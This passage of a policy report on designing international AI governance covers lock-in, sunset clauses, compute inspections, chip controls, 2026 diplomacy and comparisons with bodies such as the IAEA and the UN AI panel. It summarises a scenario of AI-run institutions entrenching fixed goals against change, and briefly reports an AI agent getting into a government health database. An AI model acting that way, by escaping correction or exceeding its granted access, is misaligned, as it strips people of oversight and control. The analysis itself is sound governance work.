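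An AI governing body could copy Norway's method by requiring two votes to change its purpose or the limits on its power, with at least a third of the directors replaced between the votes. This process would be far too slow for technical standards, which a simple majority should be able to change within weeks.

### A body that nobody can correct

Many defences against capture also protect an institution from people with good reasons to change it. If it has its own income, chooses its own trustees and gives no member a veto, outsiders may be unable to stop it when it goes wrong. Tremmel argues in *Constitutions as non-tyrannical contracts between generations* that a constitution can be tyrannical if it puts the will of dead generations above that of the living.

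AI could make this problem much worse. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution with artificial general intelligence could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

Written rules leave gaps, and later generations interpret them in their own way. An institution could instead store AI systems that understand its founders' aims in detail and can judge new cases as the founders would have. Keeping several copies would protect these systems from corruption. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 1 in 100,000, and the institution can repair corrupt copies from the intact ones.

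Next, AI systems would replace the staff, because people have their own ambitions and change their minds. The institution could test its AI systems in simulations and restart an unaltered copy whenever it suspected that one's goals had changed. Finally, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could prevent any rival from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

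Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are less sure of the second step than of the others, because it requires a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody yet has. In the third step, they also assume far more agreement among great powers than exists today.

Still, a designer should worry about weaker versions of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that states have changed in the past because foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, new technology favoured different values, or people inside the state rebelled. Those events ended many bad governments as well as some good ones. A body that replaced its inspectors with AI systems would lose the employees who refuse unlawful orders or tell journalists about them. Keeping copies does not help, because it preserves the founders' mistakes along with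 their good ideas. People should therefore keep holding the posts that issue stop orders, appoint directors and interpret the charter, even if AI could do the work more cheaply.

Stability can still be valuable. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A governing body designed this way would protect its procedure for changing the rules much more strongly than the rules themselves.

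#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule or an institution on a set date unless somebody renews it. Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire regularly because, as the Illinois News Bureau recounts, he thought the dead should not rule the living. He proposed a limit of 19 years, which is about as long as constitutions typically last. Expiry accounts for only four of the 218 deaths of international organisations. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, whose founding treaty expired in 2002.

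Sunset clauses force people to defend an old rule, but they also give its opponents a regular chance to end it. Suppose the whole governing body needs a majority of its nine boards to renew it every ten years. It would face seven votes before its 75th year. If the boards are independent and each has a 20% chance of capture at every vote, there is a 2% chance that captured boards could block any one renewal. The chance of losing at least one of the seven votes is about 13%, which alone exceeds the 10% total risk that the 75-year target allows.

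The institution itself should have no expiry date. Sunset clauses are better suited to powers it might be tempted to keep, such as emergency orders, secrecy rules and special access to private data. Technical standards should expire too, perhaps every two years. If the boards miss the deadline, the old standard should stay in force for a few months so that a developer can't escape regulation by delaying a meeting.

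#### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review makes outsiders examine the institution at fixed intervals without threatening to close it each time. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray has since proposed that such reviews compare an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which helps to distinguish a temporary lull from lasting decline. Reviewers of an AI body could track how many models it tested, how often it overruled a developer and how many days it took to act on an incident.

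The reviewers should examine a random sample of the body's decisions as well as count its activity, because a captured body can still hold many meetings. The sample should include cases in which the body did nothing. The body's own directors should not choose the reviewers. If the reviewers recommend a change, the boards should have to vote on it within six months and publish their reasons, because the review may otherwise be ignored.

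Every second review should ask whether the body is still needed. Staff rarely volunteer that their work is finished, and organisations often find new tasks instead, which are sometimes worthwhile. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little of the trade integration it was founded for in 1975, but it later built what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Still, governments should have to openly approve any new purpose for a body that can shut down a company's research. If they replace the body, its charter should transfer its inspection records, endowment and outstanding promises to the successor before the old body closes.

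## Reaching every country that matters

Even a charter that lasts a century achieves little if the companies building frontier AI work in countries that never signed it. If every UN member except the United States and China joined a governing body, it would include 191 of the UN's 193 members, but developers would still train nearly all of the strongest models outside those countries. An institution's reach therefore depends much more on whether it includes the countries where developers build frontier AI than on how many members it has.

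### What different clubs would cover

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so a country's share of the world's AI computing power is a rough guide to how much development happens there. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at about 75%, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. The first two figures match a May 2025 count of large computing clusters by the research group Epoch AI. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records and covers chips supplied since 2022. It puts 72% of their computing power in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

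| Who joins | Share covered, May 2025 estimate | Share covered, October 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except China | 85% | 90% |
| Everyone except the United States | 25% | 28% |
| Everyone except both | 10% | 18% |
| Only the United States and China | 90% | 82% |

A club of two countries would cover more than four times as much computing power as a club of the other 191. The columns are based on different methods, so they do not show that the American share is falling. The United States received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures.

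Even 18% overstates how much a club with neither the United States nor China would cover. A chart that Poleg built from Epoch's database of notable models shows that those two countries have nearly all the computing power used for frontier training.

The 90% figure for a club without China is misleading in a different way. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, but China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If the club held back a dangerous capability, a Chinese developer might have it about half a year later.

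Companies also own computers outside their home countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and American law can apply to these companies abroad. A charter should therefore cover a developer if its headquarters or its computers are in a member country. It should not name the countries that matter, because the list may change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile, citing limited electricity supply, permitting rules and political opposition, while Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital.

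### Four designs

Most proposals for reaching these countries are versions of four designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes three that could support one another, and Abecassis and colleagues propose the fourth.

| Design | Members | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety agency | Countries with AI safety institutes at first, then others | Sets common safeguards and checks that national regulators apply them |
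| Chip agreement | Countries that make advanced chips and countries that want to buy them | Denies chips to countries without an approved regulator |
| Joint laboratory | The United States, its allies and their companies | Trains frontier models itself |
| Partnership of middle powers | European and other mid-sized economies | Trains shared models and bargains with them |

#### A safety agency with inspections

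The agency would leave most of the work to national regulators. Each would make developers report a frontier training run in advance and later submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to submit safety cases. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, report large data centres and let outsiders test models before release. Belfield proposes starting with joint testing by national safety institutes, then agreeing on safeguards and monitoring compliance, and finally trying out inspections of data centres.

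Inspectors would mainly be looking for secret training runs. One method is to send a cryptographic challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that is busy with undeclared work will not reply in time, and the inspector learns only that it was busy, which protects the company's secrets. Suppose that a company diverts 5% of a data centre's chips to a secret run. The chance that n random challenges reach at least one of them is

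1 − 0.95^n

so 90 challenges would be 99% likely to do so. A chip serving ordinary customers might also miss the deadline, and inspectors would have to compare every missed reply with the data centre's usage reports.

The method fails if the inspectors do not know that a data centre exists, and a secret one could be fairly small. Several governments' rules have used 10^26 operations as the threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a unit of computing power, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of that length needs about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be enough for more than 20 such runs at once,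 if somebody gathered the chips in large data centres.

Inspectors would therefore need a reliable inventory before they could check anything, and nobody has one for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent attempts. One added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, and the other estimated how much compute their models would need. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the researchers are confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. A total of 2.8 million would be about 16% of the 17.1 million worldwide in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. An agency could use both methods to test a country's own declaration, and inspect wherever the gap was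 largest.

The agency is weakest after it finds a violation. Only the national government can send officials to shut down the data centre, and that government may see the developer as a national asset.

#### A chip agreement

Belfield's chip agreement would let the agency threaten to cut off a country's imports of the most advanced chips, because only countries whose regulation met the agency's standards could import them. The agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Each chip would get a unique number in a registry, sellers would record every transfer, and auditors would visit buyers at random to check that they had the chips. Later chips might have hardware that reveals their location.

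The threat is credible because so few companies can make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. China cannot easily replace it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

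But some chips get past existing controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. An exporting country can also loosen its controls. In January 2026 the United States began to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit up to one million chips. A treaty should require several exporting countries to agree before any of them loosens its controls.

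More seriously, the agreement would do little to restrain the United States, which has the most chips. Taiwan depends on American support and is unlikely to refuse American chip orders just because an inspector has complained about a laboratory in California. The agreement could therefore punish China but not the United States, so it would cover only one of the two countries that matter most.

Better algorithms could weaken the agreement further, as Belfield acknowledges. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. If developers can do more with fewer chips, the registry has to track ever smaller purchases.

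#### A joint laboratory

Governments could also train frontier models together. In Belfield's version, the United States and its allies would start with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Verification would be easiest under this arrangement because the members' own staff would work in the building. The members would still need the agency and the chip registry to find out whether anyone else was training a rival model.

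Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI counts in the whole world today.

A single laboratory would also concentrate power and secrets in one place. If the United States led and hosted the project, it could probably dictate decisions, which would fail the decentralisation test. Thieves would also have a single target for all the project's secrets. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a hostile state. Since China would be invited to negotiate only at the end, it would have a strong reason to speed up its own programme in the meantime.

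#### A partnership of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies face a bad choice between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind without them. They propose that these countries pool their computers, researchers and data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, about a fourteenth of the American total. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but competing at the frontier is getting more expensive. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues argue, however, that companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier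 with far less money than the leaders.

The partners could inspect their own models as closely as they liked, but they would have no right to enter an American or Chinese data centre. They could still set conditions for selling to their customers. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. Such a rule would earn a partial grade for reach, because it would cover foreign developers that sell in those markets but miss a model that a company trained and used only internally.

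The partnership would also add another competitor. If it caught up, safety could suffer, because research on technology races suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Three of these designs borrow from nuclear history. The agency draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the chip agreement draws on the NPT. The joint laboratory draws partly on plans from the 1940s to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history and collects the main objections. According to these objections, AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons have one purpose. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about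 its risks. AI is also digital and hard to detect.

That last difference matters most for inspectors. They can weigh uranium, and a country that gives some away has less left. But a developer can copy a model's parameters and keep the original, so even a perfect count of chips would not show who already has a dangerous model.

Inspection may also require more trust than rivals have in each other. One study in Hatz's review, on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI inspector who examined a model directly would see some of a company's most valuable secrets. Methods that reveal only whether a chip is busy are attractive for this reason, even though they reveal less about the danger.

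The political history of nuclear control is more useful than the technical comparison. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of fissionable materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT succeeded two decades later, after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons. By that reasoning, China will probably reject any chip agreement that preserves an American lead. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has already accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

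Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is valuable, and that governments in the 1940s seriously considered ideas that would normally seem extreme. That is fair, but they considered such proposals only between about 1944 and 1951.

### Diplomacy in 2026

In 2024, the UN counted a hundred countries that belonged to none of the seven main AI initiatives. Yet Chesterman recalls that there was no appetite or money for an ambitious new institution at that year's Summit of the Future. Interest has grown since. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI in September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

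The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026 President Trump ordered it to leave 66 international organisations. It still took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

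China is building an institution of its own. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Ten of them are African (Arab48, *بقيادة صينية*, 2026). Shortly before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI governance arrangements. The design was unusual because it was open to any country, without a test of political values, and put development first. It also had the least formal structure, scoring one out of five on a scale that counted a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO now has a founding agreement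 and a list of members, but because it was built to widen access to AI, it may never want to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway put forward the proposal closest to a safety agency, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. They call for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

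Being able to call a meeting falls far short of being able to stop a training run. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and does not define the thresholds. Britain, France, the United States and China did not sign it. Even if the signatories held all the computing power outside the United States and China, they would have 18% of the total.

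At the Security Council two days later, Kratsios, for the United States, said that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, while Fu, for China, called for closer cross-border cooperation and promoted China's own initiative. The heads of the American developers were more willing than their government to accept international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify compliance. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards and rapid incident reporting.

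Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House the next day. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow American-Chinese deal on AI incidents among the week's results. The deal has few powers, but it is the only arrangement of the year that puts the two governments in direct contact about AI accidents, and it may matter more than declarations with many more signatures. Each country is also exposed to the other's accidents, which is the closest parallel so far to the mutual vulnerability that preceded the NPT.

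On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline.

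Kazakhstan signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, helped to found WAICO and joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips and AI. A country can do all three because none of these groups yet requires its members to do anything difficult.

### Everyone, or a small club first

Universal membership has practical as well as moral advantages. AI incidents can happen outside the country that developed the system. In September, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. A system for reporting incidents therefore needs every country, including those that will never train a frontier model. Countries that had a say in the rules are also more likely to report their own failures.

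But 193 countries will not agree quickly on who may enter a data centre. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War, although he counts the treaty protecting the ozone layer as a case of swift action. Waiting for every country to agree could therefore delay the institution until after a disaster.

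A small club can start sooner, but its membership has to suit its task. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN but is open to other forms, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, finds the G7 and G20 more focused. The G7 leaves out China, but the G20 includes both China and the United States. Britain has also promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That makes the G20 the better place to negotiate limits on training, even though the United States currently rejects any global regulator.

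A club without China could still require testing and security, since these would protect its members whatever China did. But it could not pause frontier training for long. Chinese models are about six months behind, so a pause much longer than that might let China take the lead. Members would expect this and refuse to pause. A club without the United States could not pause most frontier training at all.

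A treaty could deal with this by having its parts take effect at different times. Incident reporting, shared testing methods and security standards would begin as soon as a few countries joined. Limits on training would begin only when every country with a frontier developer had accepted them and admitted inspectors. Each government could then sign without fear of being the only one bound by the limits.

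The treaty would have to define those countries carefully. If the limits began once members held 90% of the world's computing power, then on the newer estimate they could begin without China. Raising the figure to 95% might not help, because estimates of China's share start at about 5%. A better rule would cover any country where a developer had built a model no more than a year behind the best one, as judged by independent tests. China would clearly count, and a Gulf state would join the list if a developer there caught up.

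This rule would let the United States or China delay the training limits indefinitely. Until both joined, the body could get at most a partial grade for reach. The body should not give them a second veto after they join, because either could use it to protect its own developers from a stop order.

The club would also have to offer something to the countries outside it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which the club could help pay for. In return, those countries would report incidents and refuse to host unregistered data centres. They should be able to join on published terms and vote on the rules that bind them. Otherwise the club would be asking most of the world to help enforce rules written by a few rich countries, while WAICO would offer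 easier terms.

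## Existing institutions measured against the requirements

No institution yet has the powers such a treaty would grant, so a designer has to learn from bodies that mostly govern other things. Six are useful comparisons: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's scientific panel on AI, the two organisations that coordinate the internet, the committee that writes capital rules for banks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and FIFA, which governs football.

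A judge can grade existing institutions by replacing frontier AI in the tests with whatever each body governs, while still asking whether its decisions take effect in the United States and China. To keep the grades consistent, a government that votes inside a body counts as part of it, so it cannot be the outsider in the accountability test. For the same reason, if a body makes a valid decision but someone else blocks its enforcement, the problem counts only against reach, not decentralisation.

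| Institution | Start | Members | Money | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | About 180 states | Compulsory dues, about a quarter from the United States, plus gifts | Its 35-member board overrules the staff, and its members control the budget |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | 40 experts | UN staff support and voluntary gifts | Nobody can change its findings, but the General Assembly can end it |
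| ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | 1998 and 1986 | ICANN has a board that several internet groups choose, and anyone can join the IETF's work | Fees from domain-name companies for ICANN; the Internet Society, meeting fees and sponsors for the IETF | Independent review panels and California's courts, in ICANN's case |
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | 1974 | 45 central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions | The Bank for International Settlements, its host | A group of central bank governors and chief regulators |
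| ICRC | 1863 | 15 to 25 Swiss citizens | Voluntary gifts, mostly from governments | Nobody outside it |
| FIFA | 1904 | 211 national football associations | Broadcasting rights, sponsors and tickets, mainly for the World Cup | Its members' congress, a sports arbitration court and ordinary courts |

### The nuclear inspectors

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its board normally decides by majority, and no member has a veto. But the United States pays far more than most members, and it has used that position to put pressure on the agency. When the agency's annual conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation in September 1982, the United States walked out, stopped taking part in the agency and withheld money. It returned the following year, after the agency confirmed Israel's standing.

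Iran has tested the agency more severely. In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. By November the inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025), but a second war began in February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency has had no access to key facilities since the first strikes. Before those strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, but it can no longer confirm where that uranium is.

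In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. China and Russia voted against the referral and lost, so the board can act over the objections of great powers. But both can veto Security Council resolutions, and Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) says observers expect them to block any new sanctions.

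The referral came 15 months after the inspectors lost access. A similar delay in AI would be more than twice as long as the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

The agency meets the requirement for decentralisation despite its dependence on the United States, because members owe their dues by law and a majority can outvote the largest payer. It also meets the durability requirement, because after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, its board approved a new model agreement that gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared sites. It only partly meets the accountability requirement, because the UN General Assembly receives and debates its annual report but cannot punish the agency.

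The IAEA's inspection powers are also limited outside Iran. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption could not require inspections in the United States or China, where most frontier development happens.

### The UN panel on AI and the dispute over its independence

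The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research for governments and covers only non-military uses of AI. It released its first assessment, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026. Within a week, critics were asking how anyone could tell that the panel was independent.

#### Who appoints the members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lets the Secretary-General run an open call and recommend 40 people. The Assembly then appoints them for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and none can work for the UN. More than 2,600 people applied. The list had only as many names as there were seats, so the Assembly could accept or refuse it but had no spare candidates to choose from.

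The Inquirer reports that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked the panel's members and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* adds that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but it could not stop the Assembly from appointing the panel in February 2026.

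In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments widely agreed that technology companies should not influence the experts, yet four of the panel's 40 experts have their main job at a large American technology company.

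#### Who pays, and what remains undisclosed

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to supply staff from existing resources, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions that would be public. According to a United Nations transcript from February 2026, when a journalist asked how an organisation running out of money could support the panel, Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds.

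*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) identifies the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth. The preliminary report does not give the amounts, the conditions, or the split between cash and in-kind help. This falls short of the Assembly's wording, which arguably requires the contributions to be public as well as the contributors.

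Members' interests are also hard to check. Candidates had to disclose every conflict of interest when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures current. But the report includes no individual declarations, so readers cannot see which members have shares, grants or consulting work that depend on the companies the panel assesses.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They also object that the report warns about developers carrying out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. The panel would have to explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence, because financial disclosure would not solve this problem.

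McNeil adds that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is partly a political choice. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

#### How the climate panel compares

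The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is less independent of governments than the AI panel. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, whereas the United Nations' *FAQ* says the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Member governments also set the IPCC's procedures. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own procedures because, as Oweke explains, governments could not agree on detailed rules.

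The IPCC is slower but more thorough than the AI panel. Each of its assessment cycles takes six or seven years and includes extensive reviews of the drafts. The AI panel wrote its first report in about six weeks.

The IPCC is better organised on conflicts of interest, though not very open. Its experts make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. The IPCC first adopted its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) in 2011, 23 years after the panel began, and governments have amended it three times since. The AI panel is not unusually late by that standard.

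The UN panel could copy stricter conflict-of-interest rules that already exist. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The European Commission's (2025) rules for the EU's panel of AI experts also call for public declarations, and for experts to be independent of every company that provides AI systems. The UN panel's members from large technology companies would probably not qualify under those rules.

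#### The replies

The co-chairs had anticipated some of these criticisms. On 19 June the journalist Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that members had felt the pull of governments and an industry-funded field but had "held the line", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She also said that consensus had a drawback, because 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center". Tucker and colleagues made much the same complaint when they asked the panel to publish its disagreements.

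At the same meeting, the other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the panel had divided into seven working groups, and that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. That makes it harder for one member to add a favourable finding unnoticed, but people outside the panel still have to trust it. Bengio also asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, which he considers vital.

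At a press conference recorded by UN Transcripts on 1 July, Bengio argued for separating evidence from policy, citing the political fights over the IPCC's summary as a warning. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, defends the panel on other grounds, arguing that the UN is imperfect but that no other body has its international reach.

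These answers deal well with governments but leave the questions about money open. The easiest fix is to publish every member's declaration and every donor's contribution. Tucker and colleagues also recommend a standing committee that can make members withdraw from a subject, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The head of the UN's digital technology office coordinates that secretariat, although Oweke says governments had been unwilling to give that office the job. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the science.

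The panel rates partial on decentralisation because one official draws up the only list of candidates and nobody outside knows whether the panel could survive losing its largest donor. It also rates partial on accountability. The Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year and could end the panel at a review in 2027, but outsiders lack basic facts about money and interests. The rating for durability is partial because the panel is so new. The panel fails on reach because no developer has to follow its advice, and advice is all it gives. It was never meant to be a regulator, and the failing mark is a reason not to treat it as one.

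### The internet's coordinators

No government runs ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, or the IETF, which writes many of the technical standards that let networks connect. A nominating committee picks eight of ICANN's 16 voting directors, groups representing domain names, address registries and ordinary users pick seven, and the chief executive holds the last seat. The United States gave up its special oversight of ICANN in 2016. The IETF has no formal membership, and its working groups seek "rough consensus" rather than voting.

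The hardest test of this arrangement was the proposed sale of .org, the domain that many charities use. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that helps fund the IETF, gets most of its income from the registry that runs .org. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The money would have given the society an endowment, so it would no longer depend on one domain. But charities feared higher prices and censorship from an owner that needed profits, and the deal would have left the registry with $360 million of debt.

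A few months earlier, ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices, which made the registry more attractive to buyers. Nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments had opposed the change. The sale needed ICANN's consent. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a California nonprofit, urged it to refuse. ICANN's board rejected the sale two weeks later.

Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of an outsider holding an institution accountable for a decision. The attorney general could demand documents, question the board's reasons and go to court. ICANN's own review process was much slower. In December 2022 an independent panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws in the way it removed the price limits, but the limits did not come back.

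ICANN and the IETF therefore pass on both accountability and decentralisation, though the most powerful outsider answers to voters in a single American state. They also pass on reach, because any network that ignored the common address system would cut itself off from the others. They pass only partly on durability, solely because they are young (ICANN is 28 years old and the IETF is 40). ICANN's difficulties with AFRINIC, the African address registry, show that its authority over its partners still has gaps.

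### Rules for banks

In June 1974, German regulators closed the bank Herstatt in the middle of its currency trades. Banks abroad had already paid it German marks and never received the dollars it owed them. Central bankers from the largest economies set up the Basel Committee later that year. Its members agree on how much capital banks should hold against losses, but these standards have no legal force until governments adopt them.

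The committee made a mistake that AI regulators could easily repeat. From 2004 its standards let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, subject to a regulator's approval. The 2008 financial crisis showed that many banks had too little. Under a revision the committee completed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models must count its risk as at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. An AI body could likewise set a fixed limit on how far a developer may relax its safeguards on the basis of its own tests.

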